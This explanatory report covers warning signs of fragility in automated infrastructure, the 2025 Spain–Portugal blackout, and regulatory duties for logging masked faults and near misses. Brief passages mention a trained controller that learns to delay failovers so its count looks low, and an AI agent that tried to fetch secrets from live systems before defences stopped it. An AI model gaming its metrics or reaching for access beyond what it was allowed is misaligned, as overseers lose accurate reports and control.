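Most useful signals show how much work the automation is doing. Control effort is the most direct, because it rises while the controlled reading stays normal. Suppose a controller uses 70% of its range, and that share rises by two percentage points a month. It would reach its limit in 15 months at that rate. But a heatwave could use up the remaining 30 points in an afternoon, so operators need to track the daily peak as well as the average.

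Counts of retries, restarts and failovers work in a similar way. In the Azure storage failure, each repeated restart was a sign that the last one had fixed nothing. The main difficulty is that healthy components sometimes restart many times by chance. If a healthy component restarts four times a month on average, it will restart nine or more times in about 2% of months. A company with 1,000 such components that investigates every count of nine or more will get about 21 false alarms a month. If it waits for 13 restarts, it will get one false alarm every three or four months but find real faults later.

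Computer memory also keeps a record of the errors it corrects. Servers store each piece of data with extra check bits, which typically let the memory correct one wrong bit and detect two. If one bit is permanently stuck, the memory corrects it every time the data is read, and the program runs normally. But the memory can't correct a second wrong bit in the same piece of data, and that error would crash the program or the server. Corrected errors are therefore a plausible warning sign of uncorrected ones, and researchers use their patterns to predict memory failures, as in *Exploring Error Bits for Memory Failure Prediction*.

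The number of corrected errors can be a misleading measure of a memory card's condition. One stuck bit that a program reads 1,000 times an hour can produce 1,000 corrected errors an hour, while 20 damaged places on another card, each read once an hour, produce only 20. The second card is probably in worse condition, so engineers should count the damaged places as well as the errors. Some faults will still come without warning, because they corrupt several bits at once with no corrected errors beforehand.

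A backup path that nobody uses produces no errors, but a company can record when it last worked. As with the unreplaced replicas in the earlier example, the longer nobody checks the path, the more likely it is to have failed. A long gap shows only that the company doesn't know whether the path still works, and it may be fine. The gap also doesn't indicate when the main path will fail.

When two forecasting models disagree, at least one of them is wrong. But agreement between models trained on the same data is only weak reassurance, because their errors may be similar. For illustration, suppose each forecast is typically off by 2 gigawatts. If the errors are independent, the forecasts typically differ by 2.8 gigawatts. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the forecasts typically differ by only 0.9 gigawatts, although each is just as inaccurate.

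### Slower recovery from small disturbances

Many systems take longer to recover from a disturbance as they approach a point of instability. Researchers call this critical slowing down. A ball in a deep bowl, for example, rolls back quickly after a push. If the bowl gradually flattens, the ball takes longer to return, and eventually a small push sends it over the edge.

A simple model shows how to measure it. Each second, a deviation x from the normal state shrinks to a fraction a of its size, and a small random disturbance e adds to it:

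x(next second) = a·x + e.

At a = 1, deviations no longer shrink and the system has lost its stable state. Below that, the correlation between one reading and the next, called the autocorrelation, equals a. The variance, which is the average squared deviation, is

variance = s²/(1 − a²),

where s² is the variance of the disturbances. The table uses s² = 1.

| Autocorrelation (a) | Time for a deviation to halve | Variance |
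|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 second | 1.3 |
| 0.80 | 3 seconds | 2.8 |
| 0.90 | 7 seconds | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 14 seconds | 10.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 seconds | 50.3 |

An operator can calculate both quantities from ordinary readings without knowing what is weakening the system. *Predicting Critical Transitions from Time Series Synchrophasor Data* (Cotilla-Sanchez, Hines and Danforth, 2012) presents evidence that measurements alone can help estimate how much time a power grid has before a critical transition. *Identifying System-Wide Early Warning Signs of Instability in Stochastic Power Systems* (2016) combines measurements from many places with a model of the network. It gives the Tokyo blackout of July 1987 as an example of the danger, when millions of air conditioners drove up demand and operators had a poor picture of the grid's condition.

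Much of the evidence that rising variance and autocorrelation warn of a collapse comes from simulated test grids, where researchers know exactly when the collapse will come. These signs are harder to interpret on real grids. Gusty wind can double the size of the disturbances, which quadruples the variance even if the grid is as stable as before. Autocorrelation doesn't change in that case, so requiring a rise in both helps avoid false alarms. But slow swings in demand can raise both by themselves, and some measurements on a grid show the rise too late to be useful.

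Operators also need a long enough record. In the model, 100 readings are too few to reliably distinguish an autocorrelation of 0.90 from one of 0.95, but 1,000 are usually enough. Taking readings more often over the same period adds little, because consecutive readings then contain much of the same information.

Critical slowing down can also be a less reliable warning sign in automated systems, because it works best when stability fades smoothly. A controller that reaches a hard limit, or a protective switch that opens at a fixed voltage, may produce no such slowing beforehand. In the thermostat example, the house recovers from a small draught about as quickly when the heater runs at 5 kilowatts as at 9, then stops recovering at 10.

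### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

More than 50 million people lost electricity when the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened 49 experts to investigate. Their *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes it as the first European blackout in which the voltage rose too high rather than fell too low.

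Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without delivering energy. Anything that produces reactive power, such as a capacitor or a lightly loaded power line, raises the voltage, and anything that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Most Spanish wind and solar farms absorbed it in a fixed proportion to their output, so a farm that halved its output also absorbed half as much, regardless of the voltage. According to EPRI (2025), Spain had for many years required renewable plants to be able to control voltage but had not used that capability.

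That left voltage control to conventional power plants. Bialek's *Iberian blackout* (2026) counts only ten that were providing it continuously that day, fewer than usual. Most were in the centre and north, while much of the solar power was in the southwest. A plant in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before. Red Eléctrica, Spain's grid operator, replaced it overnight but concluded from that morning's security assessment that no replacement was needed for the rest of the day (ENTSO-E, *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, 2025).

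Voltage began to vary noticeably at 10:30. Power and voltage later swung back and forth in two oscillations. POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) gives their frequencies as 0.63 cycles a second from 12:03 to 12:08 and about 0.2 from 12:19 to 12:22. The first came from the electronics that connect generators to the grid in part of southern Spain. The second was a familiar pattern in which distant parts of the European grid swing against each other.

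Operators in Spain and France reduced exports and reconnected power lines, and the oscillations died down. But the same power now flowed through more lines, so each carried less and produced more reactive power. This raised the voltage, which Bialek stresses was no surprise. At 12:26, Red Eléctrica asked a thermal power plant to start up and help control voltage. The plant could not connect before 14:00, according to *Spain’s Historic Blackout Blamed On Poor Voltage Control* (2025), a summary of the Spanish government's investigation.

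Modern Power Systems (2025) reports that at 12:32:00, voltage was below 420 kilovolts and there were no notable oscillations. The grid looked as if it had recovered. Then large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts, and voltage rose again. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. Less than half a minute later, Spain and Portugal were losing synchronization with the rest of the European grid.

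### How much warning each signal gave

| Signal | Who could observe it | Time before the first large disconnection |
|---|---|---|
| Few plants controlling voltage in the south | Red Eléctrica | Hours |
| Growing variations in voltage | Red Eléctrica | About two hours |
| First oscillation | Grid operators in Spain and France | 30 minutes |
| Second oscillation | Grid operators in Spain and France | 14 minutes |
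| Final rise in voltage | Red Eléctrica | Under a minute |
| Rooftop solar panels switching off | Some inverter manufacturers, from data analysed later | None in practice |

A warning helps only if it leaves enough time for the remedy to work. The thermal plant needed 94 minutes to come online, so Red Eléctrica would have had to call on it by about 11:00 to have it running before the collapse. At that point, the only signs were the low number of plants and voltage variations within the normal range. The oscillations were more alarming, but they came too late to start that plant, and the usual response to them made the voltage problem worse.

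Spain also had shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power. At 12:32, about 42% of their capacity was not connected. Staff had disconnected some of the reactors during the oscillations, when voltage was temporarily low. The reactors had to be switched by hand, so much of this apparent reserve was useless with less than a minute left. A signal based on spare capacity should include only capacity that can respond in time.

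The voltage readings were misleading. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on lines where most of Europe allows 420, and generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. When the Granada transformer disconnected, the voltage on the transmission side was 417.9 kilovolts. The last readings before the next large loss, near Badajoz, were between 429.9 and 434. An alarm set at the legal limit would not have sounded at either site. Some generators' protection was set to disconnect them at lower voltages than the rules allowed, a defect that could have been found by inspection but not from voltage trends.

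These events would not have stood out in official statistics either. The gruizlegal blog post *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026) reproduces the panel's assessment that neither oscillation met any criterion on Europe's incident scale. Voltage in Spain stayed more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds, but the scale counts such episodes only if they last longer than 30 seconds.

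It is harder to establish whether there were clear warnings on earlier days. S&P Global's *Spain blackout probe to focus on reasons for overvoltage* (2025) notes that Spanish media pointed to an incident on 22 April. The head of the electricity companies' association claims that Red Eléctrica, the grid operator, failed to correct a structural weakness in voltage control after multiple alerts, according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026). She has an interest in blaming Red Eléctrica, because Spain's regulator is investigating the power companies as well.

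### What automatic protection did, and what AI did not

Protection systems disconnected each generator to save its equipment. Disconnected generators no longer absorbed reactive power, so voltage rose and more generators disconnected. As the grid lost generation, its frequency fell, and automatic systems cut off customers to rebalance supply and demand. This is the right response to a power shortage, but customers' equipment also absorbs reactive power, so Bialek concludes that cutting them off raised the voltage further. Red Eléctrica (2025) maintains that its defence systems worked as planned but could not isolate an incident of this kind. Protection systems also cut the lines to France, and the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance.

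None of the causes listed in ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) involves AI. The automation involved in the cascade followed fixed thresholds, and Bialek attributes the first oscillation to malfunctioning controls at one solar plant. The blackout is therefore evidence about automatic protection and missed signals, not about machine-learning models.

The 2025 Iberian blackout was also partly a case of too little automation. The panel's simulations indicate that more reserve for absorbing reactive power could have prevented the cascade, and reactors that switched on automatically would have supplied some of that reserve. The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the panel wants automated voltage control that acts faster than people can.

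The restart exposed another weakness. Engineers tried to restart several regions from local power plants, but the attempts failed in Galicia, Andalusia and elsewhere, and neighbouring areas had to supply the power. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports the regulator's warning that nobody has ever fully tested the restoration process. This information was available years before the blackout and was a reason to expect a slower recovery, though nobody could have predicted the blackout from it.

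### Comparing the signals

The table combines the Iberian evidence with cases from earlier sections. Warning times are rough, because they depend on how fast each weakness grows.

| Mechanism | Signal | Typical warning time | Strength of evidence | Main false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking safety margin | Control effort near its limit | Seconds to months | Strong where the limit is known | A brief, harmless peak |
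| Repeated faults behind automatic repair | Retries, restarts and failovers | Seconds to weeks | Moderate, mostly from incident reports | Chance, or a planned update |
| Failing memory | Corrected errors in new places | Days, or none | Moderate | One stuck bit that programs read often |
| Decaying backup | Time since last successful use | Months to years | Plausible, with few direct tests | A backup that still works |
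| Conditions unlike the training data | Disagreement between models | Hours to days | Mixed | Two models that differ on an ordinary day |
| Gradual loss of stability | Higher variance and autocorrelation | Depends on how fast stress builds | Good in theory and simulation | Larger or slower disturbances |
| Lost practice | Worse results in drills | Months | Moderate for pilots, weak elsewhere | An unusually hard drill |
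| Latent defect or unknown shared dependency | Often none | Often none | Strong, from several accidents | Not applicable |

Because collapses are rare, even a good signal produces mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a grid collapses once in 20 years, and a signal appears before nine collapses in ten but also on 1% of ordinary days. Over 20 years, the operator can expect about 73 false alarms and 0.9 true ones, so an alarm is right about 1% of the time. An alarm like that may justify running one extra power plant for the afternoon, but not cutting off customers. NESO describes oscillations as a normal part of running a grid, so treating each one as an emergency would be expensive.

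Acting on a warning can make it hard to tell whether the warning was right. In October 2025, Red Eléctrica told the regulator about new sudden voltage variations, according to *Is another major blackout on its way to Spain?*, a summary by the aggregator Briefly. Spain then tightened its voltage rules and began authorising renewable plants to control voltage, so the absence of another collapse would not prove that the variations were harmless.

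### When a low reading earns a reward

A signal becomes less useful once people are rewarded, or software is trained, to keep it low. Suppose a cloud company rewards a team for reducing its 400 failovers a year, and half of the faults that trigger them clear within five seconds. The team can program the software to wait five seconds before it acts. Failovers fall to 200, but users wait longer during every fault and no component has become more reliable. A controller trained to minimise failovers could learn the same delay without anyone intending it.

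Other signals are just as easy to improve without making the system any less fragile. A manager can reset the time since a backup last worked by testing it for a minute at night, when there are few users. The count of memory errors falls if the software stops logging repeats. A team that reports control effort as a percentage of the maximum can lower the figure by defining a higher maximum.

Lenient rules can have a similar effect even when nobody cheats. Spain required conventional plants to deliver the specified reactive power at least 75% of the time. A plant could meet that standard and still fall short in every hour of high voltage, when the grid needed the support. Several large plants missed even this target without being penalized. A penalty for missing it would have given them a reason to comply when that was easy, but not necessarily during the more difficult hours.

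A signal is harder to manipulate when someone else chooses when to measure it. An independent team could switch a service to its backup at a randomly chosen busy hour, or compare the failover log with interruptions that customers recorded themselves. If logged failovers fall by half while customers' interruptions stay the same, the operating team has probably changed how it counts failovers rather than the system itself.

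## What monitoring of tail risk could regulators require?

Operators could record most of the warning signs described in the last section, but few would choose to publish a rising count of failovers or a failed drill. Regulators could make them do so. European, British and American rules already require incident reports, tests and lists of suppliers, but they contain much less about faults that software corrects before customers notice.

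### What the law requires at the end of 2026

| Rule | Main duties | Does it capture a fault corrected before customers notice? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), for financial firms | Report major incidents, keep a register of technology suppliers, test systems; regulators oversee critical suppliers directly | Normally not |
| EU NIS2 directive, for energy, transport, cloud services and other sectors | Manage security risks, report significant incidents | Only if the company volunteers it as a near miss |
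| EU Critical Entities Resilience directive, for essential services that governments designate | Assess risks from all hazards, report significant disruptions | Only if it could have caused a significant disruption |
| UK impact tolerances, for financial firms | Set the longest tolerable disruption to each important service and stay within it | Not reported, but a test might expose it |
| UK critical third parties regime, for suppliers that the Treasury designates | Report serious incidents, test resilience | Normally not |
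| NERC standards, for the North American grid | Keep reserves, train operators, report large losses, review protection equipment | Partly |
| US Regulation SCI, for exchanges and clearing houses | Report disruptions, take part in joint tests | Only if it degraded a system |
| EU AI Act, for safety components of critical infrastructure | Log events, provide human oversight, report serious incidents | Logged but not reported, from December 2027 |

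DORA classifies an incident as major mostly by its effects, such as how many clients it reaches and how long it lasts. Several small incidents can count as one major incident if they have the same apparent cause, occur at least twice within six months and together do enough harm. This could capture a payment system that keeps failing for a few minutes at a time, but it would miss one whose failures never reach a client, because their combined harm is still close to zero.

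NIS2 defines a near miss as an event that could have compromised a service but did not, which describes masking well. Reporting near misses is voluntary, but cloud providers must report incidents that meet thresholds set by the European Commission, such as a complete loss of service for more than 30 minutes.

EU countries apply NIS2 and the Critical Entities Resilience directive through national laws, and some are late. ChannelNews' *L'Assemblée nationale adopte la loi Résilience en première lecture* (2026) reports that French deputies approved a law implementing both on 17 November 2026, after a two-year delay, and that a joint committee of the two chambers still has to consider it. The government expects the law to cover more than 18,000 companies.

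UK impact tolerances rely on testing more than reporting. A bank that sets a one-day limit on disruption to payments must be able to restore them within a day in a severe but plausible scenario. If the scenario includes the loss of the bank's failover software, the test could reveal a weakness that the software has been masking, but the bank largely chooses its own scenarios.

The two American regimes collect more information about small events. Under NERC's standards, the owners of grid protection equipment must check whether it disconnected a line or generator by mistake, even if no customer lost power. NERC also collects counts of these mistakes and of all the equipment's operations. These records are close to a log of automatic interventions, but they leave out cases where software masks a problem by calling on reserves. Regulation SCI requires exchanges to report serious disruptions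 immediately and to list minor ones in a quarterly summary. Exchanges don't have to report a fault that a backup absorbed without degrading the system.

The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically. Sharma and Pursiainen explain that the Act covers AI whose failure could endanger health, safety or property and seriously disrupt infrastructure. Many forecasting tools and cloud-repair agents may fall outside this definition. The Act allows systems to run fully automatically as long as people with suitable training and authority can oversee them. Operators need to keep the logs for only six months, which is too short to compare one winter with the next.

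Italy has gone further on enforcement. Since 30 September, it has had criminal penalties for failing to adopt required safeguards or human oversight for high-risk AI, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

### Why reporting thresholds hide the trend

Most of these rules base reporting on how much harm an incident did. Automation reduces that harm, so it also reduces the number of reports, even if the system is getting weaker.

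Suppose a service has 100 faults a year and must report any interruption longer than 30 minutes. Interruptions last 20 minutes on average, and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which short ones are common and long ones rare. The share that exceeds 30 minutes is e^(−30/20), or 22%, so the regulator receives about 22 reports a year. Better automation then cuts the average to five minutes. The share falls to e^(−30/5), or 0.25%, and the regulator receives about one report every four years.

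If faults double to 200 a year, the regulator can expect a report every two years instead of every four, and would need decades of reports to detect the change. A log of automatic corrections would show the increase within a year.

Lower reporting thresholds would help only if a weakness had some effect to report. A near-miss rule based on spare capacity could have required Microsoft to report the missing servers in its gateway before the outage of November 2026. But no incident report could have revealed the July defect if, as Microsoft maintains, it had no effects until then.

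### Britain's argument over near misses

British legislators have spent much of 2026 debating a gap in incident reporting. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would amend 2018 rules that require companies to report an incident only after it has significantly disrupted a service. In the debate recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan said these rules left concerning incidents unreported and gave a distorted picture of how resilient essential services are.

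The bill would also cover incidents that are likely to have a significant impact. The government broadened the test in September by widening the data that companies must consider, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). An initial report would be due within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72, according to *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (Business Quarter, 2026). The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December.

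Under Narayan's narrower proposal for near misses, only data centres would have to report incidents that could have had a significant impact but didn't. In a UK Parliament amendment paper, Baroness Neville-Jones proposes deleting the words "could have had", which would remove near misses from the definition.

Even with that wording, the duty may not cover the software that masked problems in the cloud outages. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* explains that a data centre service means the building and its supporting systems, such as power and cooling. The bill covers sites with a computing load of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company uses the site only for its own needs. Microsoft wants to exclude data centres that support other regulated digital services, to avoid duplicate obligations. This exclusion would probably exempt many cloud companies' own sites from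 the near-miss duty.

The MP Iqbal Mohamed made the proposal closest to a log of masked faults. His amendments would have made new kinds of failure in machine-learning systems a factor in deciding whether to report an incident, even if something had "mitigated or prevented" the harm. Narayan opposed singling out one source of risk, and the committee dropped the proposal, according to TheyWorkForYou's transcript of the February debate. Written evidence published by UK Parliament supported a similar change, arguing that counts of affected users don't reflect how unpredictable autonomous systems are.

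By October the government had moved partly towards this. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament the country had to prepare for AI agents that act beyond their instructions. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) reports that the government would also look at how to identify and report near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that this was only under consideration and might apply to operators but not AI companies (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced*).

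A government amendment followed on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents occur, with detailed rules to come later. Jack Miller, in *Cyber security*, writes that the amendment applies when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. At his own company, an agent tried to fetch secrets from live systems and the defences stopped it. Because no incident followed, reporting it would be voluntary at most. Miller sells AI security, so he has an interest in wider rules, but the lack of a requirement to report such near misses is a real gap.

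### Reactions to the November outages

The outages of November 2026 led to more demands for information than proposals for new duties. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee of the US House of Representatives, asked Microsoft and the government's cyber defence agency for details and warned of "concentration risk". Maggie Miller reports in *Microsoft faces Washington scrutiny after global outage* that it was unclear whether other committees would act. Germany's digital ministry expected significant economic effects. According to IBTimes Australia, the British minister Luke Pollard called for "greater resilience".

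In *Questions for Public Administrations* (2026), the Document Foundation, which promotes open-source software, asks public bodies more specific questions: when they last tested their contingency plans, what the result was, and which clinical and court functions depend on one supplier. It also wants them to commit to public audits of these dependencies. The foundation would gain if public bodies bought less from Microsoft, but a hospital could usefully answer these questions whichever software it prefers.

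*British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reports that a House of Lords committee urged ministers to widen cyber regulation and give regulators enough resources to enforce it. The committee published its critical report four days after Microsoft's outage began, but the report came from a longer inquiry into national resilience and isn't evidence of a response to the outage.

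### Public reports and confidential ones

Cloud companies already publish accounts of some of their failures. AWS promises a public summary when an event has broad and significant customer impact and, for example, a large share of a service's infrastructure fails. Its list has 18 summaries since 2011, and much of what outsiders know about automated recovery comes from one of them. But AWS sets the criteria itself, and they require harm to customers, so near misses don't qualify.

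Voluntary reports also give readers few guarantees. Microsoft's report on the November outage carries a notice that disclaims all warranties about the information and forbids copying without permission. This is ordinary legal caution, but a regulator pooling evidence from many companies would need them to vouch for their information and allow it to be copied.

Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), collecting reports of events that harmed nobody. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can confidentially report a mistake or hazard, and NASA removes their names before it shares the report. NASA has no power to punish anyone, which gives people a reason to trust it. The FAA generally won't penalise someone for an unintentional violation if they reported it within ten days, although this protection excludes accidents and crimes.

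EU aviation law combines mandatory and voluntary reporting. Staff must report certain hazards and equipment faults even if the flight landed safely, and the law limits how employers and authorities can use their reports against them.

Reporting systems depend on someone noticing the event. A cloud engineer can't report a failover that the software completed but never displayed. For the same reason, many airlines also analyse data recorded on ordinary flights, which can reveal patterns that crews missed. Software operators would need both staff accounts of surprising events and automatic logs of routine corrections.

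The number of voluntary reports is a poor measure of risk because it can rise when flying becomes more dangerous or when staff become more willing to report. Analysts identify trends from automatically recorded data and use the voluntary reports to explain them.

### Five possible duties

Regulators could build on existing rules. Each duty below addresses a weakness that a count of incidents can miss.

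| Duty | What operators record | Who sees it | Main cost | Likely evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log automatic interventions | Each correction and the spare capacity left | The regulator gets quarterly counts and can inspect the log | Staff time to review serious cases | Delaying or relabelling corrections |
| Measure reserves with automation off | Capacity that operators can still use | The regulator and neighbours that rely on it | Test time and some lost output | Testing at a quiet hour |
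| Hold timed manual drills | Time to diagnose and act, and the share of drills passed | The regulator | Staff time and simulators | Choosing the best crew or a familiar fault |
| Pool supplier and model registers | Suppliers, their suppliers and the models behind each product | Regulators; companies see totals | Matching names and keeping records current | Naming a reseller instead of the source |
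| Run joint stress tests | Shortfalls when many companies lose the same service or model | Regulators and participants | Months of preparation | Negotiating a mild scenario |

Mohamed's amendment is the legislative proposal closest to requiring an intervention log, but it covered individual incidents involving new kinds of failure. The idea of requiring operators to count routine corrections and report the trend is an inference from the evidence on masking. The counts could be reported in summaries modelled on the quarterly ones under Regulation SCI, and analysed using the nuclear industry's methods for studying accident precursors.

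The software would write the log, so the main expense would be staff time. In the earlier example, 40 of a cloud company's 400 failovers a year left almost no spare capacity. If an engineer spent two days reviewing each of those, the reviews would take 80 days a year, about a third of one engineer's working time. The rule would have to define a correction by its effect, such as moving work from one component to another. Otherwise a company could move its retries into another program and stop counting them. The rule would also have to cover corrections made by a supplier's software, or a company could make its record look better by outsourcing.

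That regulators could require operators to measure reserves with automation off is also an inference. The closest existing rule is NERC's, which requires grid operators to hold enough reserve to cover their largest single loss and restore the balance within 15 minutes. That rule tests whether the whole system recovers, regardless of which software helped. Suppose a grid operator reports 1,000 megawatts of reserve, of which 400 depend on software that reduces heating in buildings. A year later it reports 1,100 megawatts, of which 600 depend on the software. Its total reserve has grown by 10%, but the part that would survive a software failure has shrunk from 600 to 500 megawatts.

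The same test should record how quickly staff can use the remaining reserves, because a reserve like Spain's manually switched reactors may be too slow to help.

NERC already requires simulator training for many grid operators, which gives them some practice in manual control. Sharma and Pursiainen call for substantial investment in simulation-based training and exercises. They argue that infrastructure should use more autonomous AI only if people can monitor it, interrupt it and take control in time. A timed drill would test whether people can take control in time. Running the drill with an unannounced fault and the automation off, and reporting the results to a regulator, would go beyond what Sharma and Pursiainen propose.

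Drills needn't take much staff time. Fourteen half-day drills a year for a crew of five would take 35 person-days. A regulator could make the results harder to manipulate by choosing the crew, date and fault rather than letting the company choose them. It should compare pass rates only between drills of similar difficulty, or companies will ask for easy ones.

Supplier registers have the strongest legal basis. DORA requires financial firms to submit theirs, and EU authorities use them to decide which suppliers need direct oversight. In November 2025 the authorities named 19 such suppliers, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. NERC's request for data centres' protection settings applies a similar idea to the grid. Regulators could extend this approach by pooling registers across sectors and recording the AI model behind each product, because a company's legal identifier can reveal that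 two brands have the same owner but not that two unrelated products run on the same model.

Regulators could check the register by also asking large suppliers to list their customers. If a hospital lists only a reseller, regulators could still link it to the model's developer if the developer lists that reseller's customers. The developer may not know who those customers are, so resellers would have to disclose them too.

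A more direct measure would limit concentration. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)* (2026) records an amendment that would have capped how many customers in one sector a managed service provider could serve. A regulator would first need a reliable register to enforce such a cap. Lord Birt has proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience, which would also make pooling simpler, but the government rejects a single regulator, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

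Regulators could require companies to take part in joint stress tests. The House of Commons Treasury Committee called in January 2026 for AI-specific stress tests of the financial sector. In 2024 the European Central Bank had 109 banks work through a simulated cyberattack that corrupted their core databases, and 28 of them carried out an actual recovery test. NERC organises a large grid exercise every two years. The tests could include a scenario in which the same model fails at every company, a suggestion inferred from the evidence on correlated errors.

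Testing companies one at a time can miss risks they share. Suppose each of five neighbouring grids needs 1,000 megawatts of reserve in a cold spell, holds 700 and expects to import 300. Each passes a test that assumes its neighbours have power to spare. If all five have relied on the same faulty forecast, none can export, and together they are 1,500 megawatts short.

The test should include a model that gives plausible wrong answers as well as one that stops working. Companies will usually notice when a model stops and can switch to another, but a wrong forecast may pass every check until demand exceeds supply. An independent team should write the scenario, because participants have an incentive to choose one they can survive.

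### Objections

Companies already complain about the amount of reporting. UK Finance, a trade body, told MPs that many of its members report the same incidents under several regimes, and the MP Alison Griffiths warned that parallel reports distract the teams handling an emergency. Sanjana Mehta of ISC2, an association of security professionals, expected unclear thresholds to make companies report too much. techUK, which represents technology firms, pointed out that almost any phishing email could cause serious harm if a company's defences are poor enough.

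These are good arguments against sending regulators a report on every near miss. They apply less to a quarterly count, which the software can compile and nobody has to write during an emergency. A single reporting desk, like the one French deputies have approved, would remove some duplication but may be hard to set up. The MP Allison Gardner said in a debate published on TheyWorkForYou that an attempt to give the health service one entry point for AI regulation had been "incredibly difficult".

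Pooled data would be as useful to attackers as the dependency maps discussed earlier. Regulators can leave detailed logs with the companies and collect only totals. They still need names in the supplier register, because totals can't reveal a shared dependency. Limiting who can access the data reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. Telecompaper reports that the UK government has proposed restricting international sharing under the bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

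Gaming is harder to prevent, because stronger penalties can make it worse. Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* lists maximum fines of £17 million or 4% of global turnover for serious breaches. Fines that large for a high number of interventions would encourage the evasions described earlier. Regulators could instead punish missing or false records and treat a high number as a reason to investigate. They could also have a separate body collect near-miss accounts, as in aviation. But the regulator still needs the power to order repairs, because protecting candour by never acting on a dangerous trend would put the public at risk.

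Drills can cause the accidents they are meant to prevent. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster began during a test of the reactor's emergency power supply. This is a strong reason to use simulators for dangerous plants and to set a clear stopping rule for every live test. Live tests can still be justified elsewhere, and DORA already requires some financial firms to let testers attack their working systems at least once every three years.

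A regulator can compare the outages that drills cause with the collapses they prevent. Suppose each live drill has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outage, so 14 drills a year cause an average of 0.014 outages. In the earlier example with one handover a year, reducing operators' failure rate from 50% to 20% would prevent an average of 0.3 collapses a year. If a drill outage is as bad as a collapse, the drills are worthwhile even if they achieve only a twentieth of that improvement. If operators already fail only 1% of the time, the drills would cause more outages than they could prevent, and the company should practise in a simulator instead.
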